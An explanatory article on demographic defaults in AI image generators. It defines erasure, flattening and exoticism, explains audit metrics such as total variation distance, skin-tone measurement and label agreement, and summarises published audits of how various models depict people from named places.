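# How AI image generators narrow the population of diverse places

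## What does it mean for a generator to narrow a population?

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Teachers, journalists and advertisers use these generators to illustrate their work, and many of the pictures show people. Suppose a teacher types "a family in Australia". Australia's population includes First Nations peoples and people with European, Asian, African and Pacific ancestry, and the prompt doesn't specify which of them to show. In May 2024 the likely result was a white family in a suburb. Leaver and Srdarov (2025), in *Generative Imaginaries of Australia*, tested short prompts like this one on five commercial generators. They report in *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches* that the typical family was overwhelmingly white.

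Any one of those pictures is reasonable, since many Australian families are white and suburban. But if nearly every request returns the same sort of family, the generator has narrowed the population, because the pictures together show fewer kinds of people than live in Australia.

A generator's *demographic default* is the kind of person it tends to show when the prompt does not specify who should appear. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that several recent models default to young white people, though the models differ a good deal. Naming a place does not reliably remove the default. Baltimore is a majority-Black city, but Google's Imagen-4 Fast showed too few Black people and far too many white people for the prompt "A person from Baltimore", according to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026).

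### From prompt to picture

Many services first have a language model rewrite the user's prompt, a step called *prompt revision*. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, gives an example in which the user asks for a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the original left ambiguous, and makes both animals cute and friendly. Google had a similar rewriter on by default for its Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 models. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, developers received the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words.

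Prompt rewriting does no harm when it makes an otter friendlier, but it can also determine what people look like. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal at home. Before the image model drew anything, the rewriter had changed the prompt to describe a Middle-Eastern couple in traditional Saudi attire preparing a traditional dish.

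Next, a component called a text encoder turns the words into long lists of numbers. It is trained so that phrases that go with similar pictures get similar numbers. The popular generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, uses CLIP, a model that learned from millions of pairs of images and texts to place both in one numerical space. The numbers for "Australia" therefore partly reflect the pictures that people have published next to that word.

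Finally, the generator draws a sample. Many pictures would fit the encoded prompt, some far more probable than others, and the system produces one. A diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps, guided by the encoded prompt. The *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* explains that OpenAI's 4o image model is instead autoregressive, building a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text. Chance plays a part in both methods, so one prompt can give quite different pictures on different runs. *An Initial Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender, 2025) counts this variation among the technology's failures. (The "default images" in its title are a separate phenomenon, the near-identical pictures that the generator Midjourney returns for unrelated prompts it cannot interpret.) The demographic default is a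 skew in the probabilities of the possible pictures toward some kinds of people.

### What a place name leaves open

A sentence can leave out a person's ethnicity without anyone noticing, but a realistic picture of a face has to show a particular skin tone, hair and features, and viewers will read a group into them. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) call this gap between what a description specifies and what a picture must show *underspecification*. One of their examples is "a man counting money in a car". The image needs banknotes of some currency and a steering wheel on one side or the other, but the prompt specifies neither. They argue that a model is likely to fill such gaps using correlations in its training data.

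Adding "in Australia" to the prompt would determine the banknotes and the position of the steering wheel, because a country has one currency and drives on one side of the road. The man's appearance would still be open, because a place with many groups has no single correct face. His face would have to come from the prompt rewriter, the text encoder's associations or the random draw.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways of handling this. One, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", keeps the picture as vague as the prompt, with stick figures, blurred features or people who face away from the viewer. Generators seldom did this unprompted in an early test. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) collected portraits from three generators in October 2022. Depending on the generator, only 1 to 6% of the pictures had no clue to skin colour according to at least one of three annotators.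 The prompts specified colour portraits, though, which made pictures of people facing away unlikely.

The other way, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is for the system to return a set of pictures that together cover what the prompt could mean. Some people interviewed for *Back to the Communities* (2025) wanted something close to this. They accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs some default but objected that it should not always be Western, and they suggested that a generator could offer pictures from a range of cultural settings. Someone would still have to decide what the range should contain and in what proportions.

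### An island with four groups

The options are easier to compare on an imaginary island where four groups, W, X, Y and Z, make up 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the population. These shares are the *reference distribution*, the population figures for comparison with a set of generated images.

A single picture of one islander cannot be compared with those figures, because shares can only be measured across a set of pictures. Small batches are not much better. A faithful generator, one that shows each group at its true rate in the long run, will still return four pictures of W in a row about once in 40 tries. A generator that shows W 85% of the time will do so in about half of all tries. A user who sees four Ws therefore has reason to suspect that the generator is not faithful, but cannot be sure. For this reason, the example here uses three imaginary generators that each produce 100 pictures of "a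 person from the island", with one person in each picture.

| Group | Share of the population | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40% | 85 | 40 | 25 |
| X | 30% | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Y | 20% | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| Z | 10% | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Members of a group look | varied | varied, where there are enough to tell | all alike | varied |

*Overrepresentation* means that a group's share of the images is larger than its share of the reference distribution. In Set A, group W's share of the images is more than twice its reference share. The other groups together lose what W gains, but unevenly: X keeps a third of its reference share, Y a fifth and Z a tenth.

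Z's single picture comes close to *erasure*, the absence or near absence of a group from images of a place it belongs to. Arithmetic alone can't settle how few pictures count as near absence; that takes judgement. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that to establish erasure, one has to state what a better output would have been and which social or historical pattern makes it better. They write about language systems, but their argument also applies to image generators. For Z, the better output might be a set with ten pictures of Z, and the pattern might be that the island's newspapers and films have ignored Z for generations. W falls from 40% to 25% in Set C, but if W has no history of being pushed out of sight, that drop is only underrepresentation.

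Set B has the right share of every group, but each Y in it is the same old fisherman in the same knitted cap, and the other groups are just as repetitive. This is *flattening*, the reduction of a varied population or culture to a few repeated features. It can be detected by *within-group similarity*, which is how alike the generated members of one group look, but not by counting the members of each group. Even within-group similarity can't reveal flattening in a group that has nearly vanished, such as Z in Set A, which appears in only one picture.

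*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) uses "erasure" for both omission, where a culture does not appear, and simplification, where it appears in only one dimension. Keeping "erasure" for omission and "flattening" for simplification is more practical because the two faults need different remedies. For example, adding more pictures of the same fisherman would fix an omission but make a simplification worse.

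Set C is the hardest to judge. Nobody is missing and nobody is a caricature, yet Z appears two and a half times as often as on the island, and a visitor who had seen only these pictures would be surprised on arrival. Whether that is a fault depends on what the pictures are for. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, separate three ideas that all go by the name of diversity:

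- On the *egalitarian* idea, equal shares are best, and Set C is perfect. Most measures of this kind ignore which group is which, so they give Set A the same score as its mirror image, with 85 pictures of Z and one of W.
- On the *representative* idea, the shares should match those of a chosen population. Set B is perfect, fishermen and all.
- On the *normic* idea, history and power count. If W has long dominated the island and kept Z out of public life, a set that leans away from W, or towards Z, is the more diverse one, and Set C may beat a set with the true shares.

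Set B passes the census test but fails on variety, and Set C does the reverse. Set A's shares are neither equal nor true to the population, but someone who looked only at its 85 varied Ws could call the set rich and lifelike.

Even the census test depends on a choice of what to compare the images with. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that the reference population often reflects someone's values, and Liu and colleagues question why a model's output should match population statistics at all, rather than, for example, the countries its users come from. For "a family in Australia", the reference could be all residents, all families, or the families of one city, and a generator might match one of these well and another badly.

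### When one group stands for the whole place

In Set A, the largest or most powerful group crowds out the rest, which is the familiar way for one group to come to represent a place. Something similar happens in text. When Qadri and colleagues collected 280 travel recommendations from a language model, every mention of Northern Europe referred to London.

A generator can also narrow a population in the opposite direction, by making a minority or a "traditional" look represent the whole place. Suppose Z, the smallest group on the island, is famous abroad for its festival costumes, and most published photographs of the island come from the festival. A generator trained on those photographs might return 85 Zs in feathers and beads. Z would then appear often, but only in costume, and W, which is four times as large, would hardly appear at all.

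Real generators do something similar. For *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion for people from 16 countries doing everyday things, generating 25 pictures per prompt. People from Papua New Guinea appeared shirtless and in face paint whether they were cooking, at work or on a flight. Egyptians wore the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, which belongs to no group in Egypt today. Ghosh and colleagues call this pattern *exoticism*, meaning that the generator exaggerates certain features of a culture, making the pictures less accurate, whatever else the prompt contains.

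Alsudais found a milder version across 206 nationalities and five ordinary activities, with traditional attire in 28.4% of the images. The newer of the two models tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, showed it only slightly less often than DALL-E 3, at 25.7% compared with 31.1%. Some people do wear traditional clothes to cook or drink coffee, so not every such image is wrong. But the rate was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa, and real differences in how people dress probably don't fully explain so large a gap.

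A generator can narrow one country's population in both ways, by leaving a group out and by showing its members as all alike. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted for "a person from Australia" or from the United States, the pictures showed light-skinned people and no Indigenous people. Adding the word "Indigenous" produced Indigenous people, but they wore traditional headgear for every activity. In the American pictures, they wore feathers even when the prompt asked for caps.

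These examples also show that a single picture can be evidence if it is odd enough, such as one of a man wearing a pharaoh's headcloth on an aeroplane, although one picture cannot establish a group's share.

### What a picture can show about a person

Real groups lack the clear borders that W, X, Y and Z have had so far, and this field uses "group" to mean several different things. Nationality is membership of a state. Ethnicity is based on a sense of shared ancestry, history or language. Race is a social category that people assign largely from appearance, and the categories differ between countries. Culture is what people do, wear, eat and believe. Skin tone is a physical trait that varies widely within most of the other categories. A Malaysian citizen may be ethnically Chinese, speak English at home, and be darker or lighter than a Malay neighbour.

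People in generated images have no nationality, ancestry or native language to ask about, so researchers can record only their *perceived race*, the category that a viewer or an automatic classifier assigns from appearance. For this reason, Fraser and colleagues avoided racial labels and recorded perceived skin colour, from lighter to darker, which they considered more objective. Their annotators still agreed less about skin colour than about gender, partly because lighting varied between the pictures.

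The categories a study uses determine which kinds of narrowing it can find. Most people in Papua New Guinea are Indigenous, so counting by race could reveal no problem with the pictures of people in face paint, even though they misrepresent the country's culture. Or suppose that groups W and X on the island have the same range of skin tones. A set with 70 pictures of W, none of X, 20 of Y and 10 of Z would then match the population by skin tone, even though it leaves out X, who make up 30% of the islanders.

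## How is a demographic default measured?

To measure a generator's demographic default, an auditor writes prompts, generates many images from each, labels the people in them, chooses a reference distribution, and computes how far the images depart from it. The auditor's choices at each step can change the result.

### The steps of an audit

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the measured default. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable, 400 times each. Software classified 99% of the people as men when the prompt was "a human being", but only 28% when it was "someone". An auditor who tried only one of these phrases would have reported a default that another phrase reverses. Results for prompts that name a place could be just as sensitive to wording, so a careful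 audit would try several versions.

Researchers then sort the people in the images into groups. Human raters are slow, so large audits tend to use software, either a classifier built for faces or a general model that answers questions about pictures. The software can't label faces it doesn't detect. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei and colleagues replaced every image in which a detector found no face. That is sensible, but if a generator often drew one group with covered faces, replacing those images would reduce the group's measured share.

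The reference distribution can be harder to obtain than the images. Many countries collect census data on race or ethnicity, but no such census covers the whole world. Wei and colleagues built a world distribution by assigning most countries' entire populations to a single racial group and using census figures to break down mixed countries such as the United States and Canada. They put all of Latin America in "Others", so a Black Brazilian and a white Argentine fall into the same category.

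### One number for the gap

*Total variation distance* (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the reference distribution and qᵢ is its share of the images. TVD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no groups in common.

In Set A from the imaginary island, W is 45 percentage points above its share of the population, X is 20 below, Y is 16 below and Z is 9 below. These differences add up to 90 points. That sum counts each misplaced picture twice, once in the overrepresented group and once in an underrepresented one, so the TVD is half of it, or 0.45. This means 45 of the 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group for the set to match the island's population.

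Set C, with 25 pictures of each group, has a TVD of 0.20. Set B has a perfect score of 0 even though its fishermen are identical, because TVD depends only on the number of pictures of each group.

TVD also hardly changes when a small group disappears. If Z's only picture in Set A became another picture of W, the score would rise from 0.45 to 0.46. *Kullback-Leibler divergence* changes much more. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each group's reference share to its image share, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the reference shares. If a group has no pictures, the ratio divides by zero and the score becomes infinite. This can happen in practice, since one of the eight generators that Wei and colleagues tested produced no Black faces in 1,000 portraits of "a person". *Jensen-Shannon divergence* stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. With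 base-2 logarithms, which the table uses for both divergences, it ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives all three scores.

| Set of images | Total variation distance | Kullback-Leibler | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| A, with Z's one picture changed to W | 0.46 | infinite | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Chance inflates these scores because a distance can't be negative, so random errors don't cancel out. Sets of ten pictures from a perfectly faithful generator of islanders would average a TVD of about 0.20, about as high as Set C's, and sets of 100 would still average about 0.07. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this noise by repeatedly drawing two random samples from one model's images and averaging the TVD between them, then subtracts it from the score. In a simulation with 64 images per model and no real difference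 between the models, the correction cut the average false distance from 0.197 to 0.008. The paper studies the colours and settings of objects, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

Scoring one trait at a time can also hide the underrepresentation of a group defined by several traits. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, 17% of the people generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were women, 14% were Black, and nearly all were young. If those traits were independent, about 2.3% of the pictures would show young Black women, but only 0.6% did. An auditor can instead compute TVD over combinations of traits, although the number of combinations grows quickly. *Multi Group Proportional Representations* (2025) describes *multi-group proportional representation*, a measure designed for many overlapping groups.

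### Skin tone

Skin tone needs no racial categories, and software can measure it on a continuous scale. Screens store colour as amounts of red, green and blue, but equal steps in those numbers don't look equally large to people. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, therefore convert the pixels to CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different. It has three coordinates:

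- L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white.
- a* runs from green to red.
- b* runs from blue to yellow.

The *hue angle*, arctan(b*/a*), describes whether a skin tone is more red or more yellow. Wilson and colleagues count a tone as dark if L* is 60 or less, and as yellowish if the hue angle is above 55 degrees.

Researchers have measured the range of skin tones in a set of pictures using ΔE ("delta E"), the perceived difference between two colours. It is 0 for identical colours and 100 for opposites such as black and white, and people can barely distinguish two faces whose skin tones differ by 5 or less. When the prompt asked simply for a person, skin tones differed from the set's mean by an average of 7.98 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model, and 4.79 in the later Stable Diffusion XL, so many viewers would hardly have noticed any variety in the later model's skin tones.

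These measurements assume that the colour in the picture is the colour of the skin. Generators tend to produce warm, cinematic lighting, and Balestri notes that lighting, camera and background can shift an apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a set of ten reference tones. To reduce this problem, Balestri's procedure evens out the contrast, corrects the colours using the brightest parts of the background, masks the eyes, lips and nostrils, and then takes the dominant colours of the remaining skin. It can't remove make-up, and the generators often gave women blush, which made their measured skin tone darker.

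With these corrections, Balestri found a difference that racial labels would not have shown. Software classified about 96% of the people from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as white, and about 97% of those from GPT Image 1.5. Yet for the prompt "a person", Google's model produced skin over 1.6 steps darker on the Monk scale than GPT Image 1.5 did. Make-up could explain part of that gap, since 99% of the people Google's model drew for this prompt were women.

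Skin tone cannot replace group membership either, and Wilson and colleagues object to using it as a proxy for race. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) objects more broadly to race-like categories that an algorithm derives from data. Race is a social position with real consequences. A measure that replaces it with a physical trait does not measure race, but readers will interpret the result as race anyway.

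### Likeness within a group

Comparing the pictures of fishermen in Set B requires a measure of how similar they are. An image model can turn each picture into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures the similarity of the pictures, with values close to 1 for pictures whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

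The measured similarity between images depends on the embedding used to compare them. CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space, captures the whole picture, including its style and composition, while a face-recognition model captures facial features. If one group's pictures are close together in CLIP but not in the face embedding, the generator may be repeating a setting or portrait style with different faces.

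A high average similarity is hard to interpret alone, because all portraits resemble one another to some extent. The *homogeneity gap* is the mean similarity inside a group minus the mean similarity between its members and everyone else. If pictures of Y have a mean similarity of 0.60 to each other and 0.45 to the other islanders, Y's gap is 0.15. But the gap can be large either because the members of Y look very alike or because they look very unlike everyone else. A varied group with distinctive features could therefore get a larger gap than a uniform group that looks like everyone else.

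### An audit of American places, jobs and names

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, a 2026 audit by Mucher and colleagues at the University of Virginia, combined TVD, skin tone and image similarity. The researchers borrowed their design from anti-discrimination law. Direct evidence of racial bias is rare, so US courts and agencies also look at neutral-seeming details that correlate with race, such as a mortgage applicant's neighbourhood or a job applicant's name. The researchers used such details in their prompts, which began with "A person from", "A person who works as a" or "A person with the last name" and ended with one of 50 places, occupations or surnames.

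The 50 cases were sampled from the places, jobs and names in which each racial group is most highly represented. The results are averages over these cases, and a random sample of American places might give different ones. Every prompt also asked for a photorealistic portrait of exactly one person, in the style of an ID photo, with a neutral expression and a clean background. This format makes faces easier to label and skin tone easier to measure, but it removes most of the clothing and scenery in which exoticism appears. It also differs from the images most teachers and advertisers want.

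The team ran each of the 150 prompts 100 times on three generators: Flux Schnell, from the German start-up Black Forest Labs; Google's Imagen 4 Fast; and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can describe images, then labelled each of the 45,000 pictures as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Finally, the researchers compared the shares for each prompt with US census data for that place, occupation or surname. These are the mean distances:

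| Generator | Places | Occupations | Surnames | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

To match the census for an average place, about 30 of Flux Schnell's 100 pictures and about 41 of Stable Diffusion's would have to show someone from a different group. Chance can explain only a small part of these gaps.

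Imagen and Stable Diffusion differed from the census in different ways. Imagen showed too many white people, and Mucher and colleagues present its skewed pictures of majority-Black Baltimore as typical of how it handled places. It underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%, and only 172 of its 15,000 pictures showed someone Gemini labelled Black. Stable Diffusion showed too few white people and often too many Asian people, including for "a CEO" and "an actor". The researchers point out that its mix would look less unusual compared with the world's population, so part of the gap comes from using an American reference.

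Which generator is the least biased depends on the measure. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones. In its pictures, the people Gemini labelled Black had an average lightness of 31.5, compared with 48.0 in Flux Schnell's and 50.1 in Imagen's. But Stable Diffusion's pictures were also the most alike, both as whole images and as faces. Its "person from Oakland" and "person from Queens" could have been the same man, with a similarity of 0.838 between two of the faces. Flux Schnell produced the most varied faces and was closest to the census, though only just ahead of Imagen.

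In Flux Schnell's pictures, people from Memphis, another majority-Black city, looked unusually alike, with a homogeneity gap of 0.140. Their average skin tone was the darkest among the places with the largest gaps. The gap measures how alike the people looked, so it doesn't show whether their racial mix matched the city's.

The surname prompts come closest to a real Set B. For "Kim", all three generators were within 0.1 of the census, which is excellent. But Imagen's pictures for that name had a homogeneity gap of 0.237, which suggests that it drew the right group but gave its members very similar faces. Some of the gap is expected, since most Americans named Kim share Korean ancestry while the other prompts cover everyone else. Determining how much would require a comparison set of photographs of real people named Kim.

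The researchers chose fast versions of the generators, partly to save money, and the scores may not hold for the slower ones. Yin and colleagues found that a sped-up model can have different defaults from the model it replaces, at least for objects. Flux Schnell's colour choices differed from its slower counterpart's by 0.203 after their correction for noise. Anyone can run the same 15,000-image audit on another model with the University of Virginia's online tool, *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, although a full run takes hours and costs money.

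### How far to trust the labels

Every census comparison rests on the racial labels. To test theirs, Mucher and colleagues had two members of the team label 300 randomly chosen images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 84% of pictures, for example, and would agree on 25% by guessing, kappa is 0.79. Kappa was 0.786 between the two human raters and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. Gemini agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, and no classifier can be expected to do much better, because the people in the pictures have no real identity to check the labels against.

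Agreement was much weaker for the Hispanic category, with a kappa of 0.463 across all three raters. Most of the disagreements were over whether a person was Hispanic or White, and Gemini tended to choose Hispanic where the humans chose White. This casts doubt on the finding that Imagen, alone among the generators, consistently showed too many Hispanic people for places, since some of them may have been White people labelled Hispanic. The main results are safer. Relabelling one picture in 100 changes TVD by at most 0.01, so moderate errors can't account for a distance of 0.3, but they could easily reverse the order of Flux Schnell and Imagen, whose scores are close.

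Other raters and classifiers have similar trouble. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to identify the race of 300 generated faces. The answers matched the prompt for 89 to 97% of the White, Black and Asian faces, but people often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another, and the researchers merged these groups into "Others". Automatic classifiers can do far worse. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model LaViDa-Dream labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. An audit of generated images of Malaysia or Singapore that used such a classifier could count most Malays as Chinese.

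Mucher and colleagues put Native and Pacific Islander people into "Other", because general-purpose classifiers are most reliable for Black, Asian and white faces. Merging groups can hide the absence of one of them. Suppose an auditor of the island merges Y and Z, and a generator returns 40 pictures of W, 30 of X, 30 of Y and none of Z. The TVD is 0.10 over the four groups but 0 over the merged categories. Merging categories can lower a TVD but never raise it. Mucher and colleagues' audit therefore cannot establish whether the generators show Native Americans or Pacific Islanders at all.

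A separate category would help less than it seems, because observers often fail to recognise members of these groups even in real life. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, two observers agreed on the race of 94 to 96% of European and African Americans but only 75% of Native Americans, whom they mostly confused with Hispanic Americans. In the records of American veterans in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, observers had recorded 58% of the people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native as White. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites survey data in which observers agreed with 98% of White participants about their race, but with only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants.

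If observers often take Native people for white or Hispanic, a count of perceived race will miss many of them in generated pictures too, and some apparent erasure will be labelling error. A worse problem is that raters would probably recognise a generated Native American most easily in feathers and beads, so a generator that drew Native people only in costume could score better than one that drew them in ordinary clothes. Stricter labelling doesn't solve this. To build a set of example faces, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) kept a racial label only if three models and the picture's caption all agreed. That removes many doubtful cases, but it favours people who fit the patterns the models have learned for their group.

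The method works worst for people of mixed descent, since Gemini had to put each person into exactly one category. They also often think others see them differently. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* analyses a survey of American prisoners in which only 49% of those who identified as multiracial thought other people would describe them that way. Skin tone offers a partial check. Wilson and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL drew multiracial people with dark skin, although most multiracial Americans are partly white, and compare this to the old "one-drop rule", which assigned people of mixed descent to the group with lower status. But "dark" here means a lightness of 60 or less, and both models' pictures of an unspecified person averaged about 58, so the threshold alone can't establish that the models treated multiracial people differently.

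Mixed descent also complicates the reference distribution. In the 2020 US census, 3.7 million people, or 1.1% of the population, were American Indian or Alaska Native alone, as the National Indian Council on Aging reports in *Census Shows Increase in Native Population*. Including people who also reported another race raises the figure to 9.7 million, or nearly 3%. The number in combination with another race had grown by 160% in ten years, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) urges caution about such comparisons because the bureau had changed its questions and how it coded the answers. The choice of figure affects how to interpret a set of pictures with no Native people. A faithful generator would produce such a set about a third of the time, for sets of 100 pictures, if the right share is 1.1%, but only about once in 20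 times if it is 3%.

### Variety without a census

Some auditors do without a reference population. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, measure how varied a generator's pictures of a country are. Language models first write questions about an object and its background, such as what type of road is visible, with a list of possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers them for each picture, and the spread of the answers gives a score:

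Diversity score = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1)

K is the number of possible answers, and H is the Shannon entropy, which grows as the answers become more evenly spread. The quantity e^H is the *Hill number*, which in ecology is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common.

Basu and colleagues applied this to 160,000 pictures of ten things, such as houses, cars and dogs but not people, in 16 countries. In these pictures, 77% of the cars in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those in the United States were on paved roads. They also had Gemini rate how wealthy and how well kept each scene looked, and it rated the scenes from India, Nigeria and Colombia as the poorest. In a check on 240 picture-question pairs, Gemini's answers matched the majority answer of three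 human raters 86% of the time.

With questions about people, the method could detect what TVD misses in Set B. For the question "What is this person wearing on his head?", the fishermen would score 0. The answers are also easier to act on than an embedding similarity, because they identify the feature that repeats. But if the question is which group a person belongs to, Set A scores 0.24, Set B 0.87 and Set C the maximum of 1. Set B has exactly the island's true shares, so a generator that matches the population scores lower than one that shows every group equally often. GeoDiv does not compare images with a census, but it still measures them against a standard of equal shares.

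A variety score also doesn't show which answers are common, so it could stay the same if a generator switched from mostly W to mostly Z. Yin and colleagues found this with object colours in 67 of 1,152 comparisons, where a similar variety score changed by no more than 0.05 although the TVD between the two models was at least 0.30.

Without a reference, it is also unclear what counts as a low score. Nigeria has many unpaved roads, and a generator that showed every kind of road equally often would misrepresent it. Basu and colleagues therefore also scored GeoDE, a collection of photographs that people around the world took of everyday objects. The real objects scored 0.60 for variety of appearance, compared with 0.44 for the generated ones, and the real backgrounds scored 0.42, compared with 0.31. This comparison makes the scores much easier to interpret, but it again relies on a reference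 distribution, this time from photographs instead of a census.

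## Who appears when the prompt names a diverse place?

A generator has a demographic default even when the prompt names no place, and that default differs between models. Wei and colleagues asked eight openly available models, released between 2023 and 2025, for a photorealistic portrait of a person. Four came from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The researchers collected 1,000 faces from each model and compared them with their own estimate of the world population's demographic makeup.

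| Model | Developers | Women | Black people | People under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | Western | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% |
| Proteus 0.3 | Western | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | 95.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% |
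| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% |
| World (estimate) | | 49.7% | 16.9% | 62.7% |

All eight models showed too many young people, and most showed too many white people. The researchers estimate that about 11% of the world's population is white, but white people made up 49% of the faces on average and more than 80% of those from Proteus, SANA and Kolors. Hunyuan-DiT, from the Chinese company Tencent, was the main exception, and about 90% of its faces were Asian. The share of Black people in images from Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 was slightly higher than their share of the world's population.

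Hunyuan was also the only Chinese model whose faces came close to matching China's population, which is about 91% Han Chinese. Writing the prompt in Chinese raised the share of white faces in Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1. It also reduced the share of women in Kolors's pictures from 46% to 0.3%, even though the Chinese prompt was gender-neutral.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's region of origin matters less than the individual model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in race between the average Western model and the average Chinese one was only 0.02, compared with a mean of 0.31 between pairs of Western models and 0.46 between pairs of Chinese models. But averaging makes the two regions look more alike than they are, since an all-white generator and an all-Asian one average out to a mixed one. Comparing individual Western models with individual Chinese ones would be fairer. Still,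 Kolors and Hunyuan have nearly opposite racial defaults, so Chinese models have no common default.

Unlike these eight models, the two that Balestri tested in January 2026 are closed and commercial, and they drew almost only white people. The software labelled no one Black or Asian in 1,600 pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It labelled 38 people Black and six Asian in the pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The two audits used different classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little, but the people drawn by both commercial models were clearly less varied than those drawn by Qwen-Image or Wan2.1.

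Image generators also have a default place when the prompt names no country. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with prompts for 36 kinds of subject, from houses and desserts to brides and farmers. Some prompts named one of six countries and others named none. Software grouped each model's pictures into clusters of similar images, and the researchers scored how similarly two sets of pictures were spread across the clusters, with 1 for a perfect match. The pictures from prompts without a country were closest to those for the United States, with a score of 0.892. Both sets leaned towards modern versions of the subjects in all five models.

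The other countries were China, India, Kenya, Korea and Nigeria. None is a rich Western country, so the study can't distinguish an American default from, say, a British or German one.

### Continents and countries in early models

A prompt that names a continent specifies even less about who should appear than one that names a country. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested which countries' people the pictures for each continent resembled. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the latest open version, to make 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts covering six continents and 27 countries. They compared two prompts by averaging the CLIP similarity of all 2,500 pairs of pictures. Pictures of "a person" were much more similar to those of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68) than to those of people from Africa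 or Asia (both just over 0.4).

The table lists the tested countries whose pictures most and least resembled those for their continent. The similarity scores varied with the gender in the prompt.

| Continent | Most similar country | Least similar country |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ethiopia (0.64–0.79) | Egypt (0.30–0.34) |
| Asia | Japan (0.70–0.79) | Bangladesh (0.42–0.49) |
| Europe | United Kingdom (0.52–0.60) | Russia (0.37–0.49) |
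| Latin America | Brazil (0.62–0.82) | Peru (0.66–0.78) |
| North America | United States (0.61–0.67) | Mexico (0.40–0.47) |
| Oceania | Australia (0.68–0.77) | Papua New Guinea (0.23–0.31) |

Population size doesn't explain this pattern. India and China each have more than ten times as many people as Japan, yet the generator's typical Asian person looked most Japanese. For Latin America, the two ranges overlap so much that the ranking means little.

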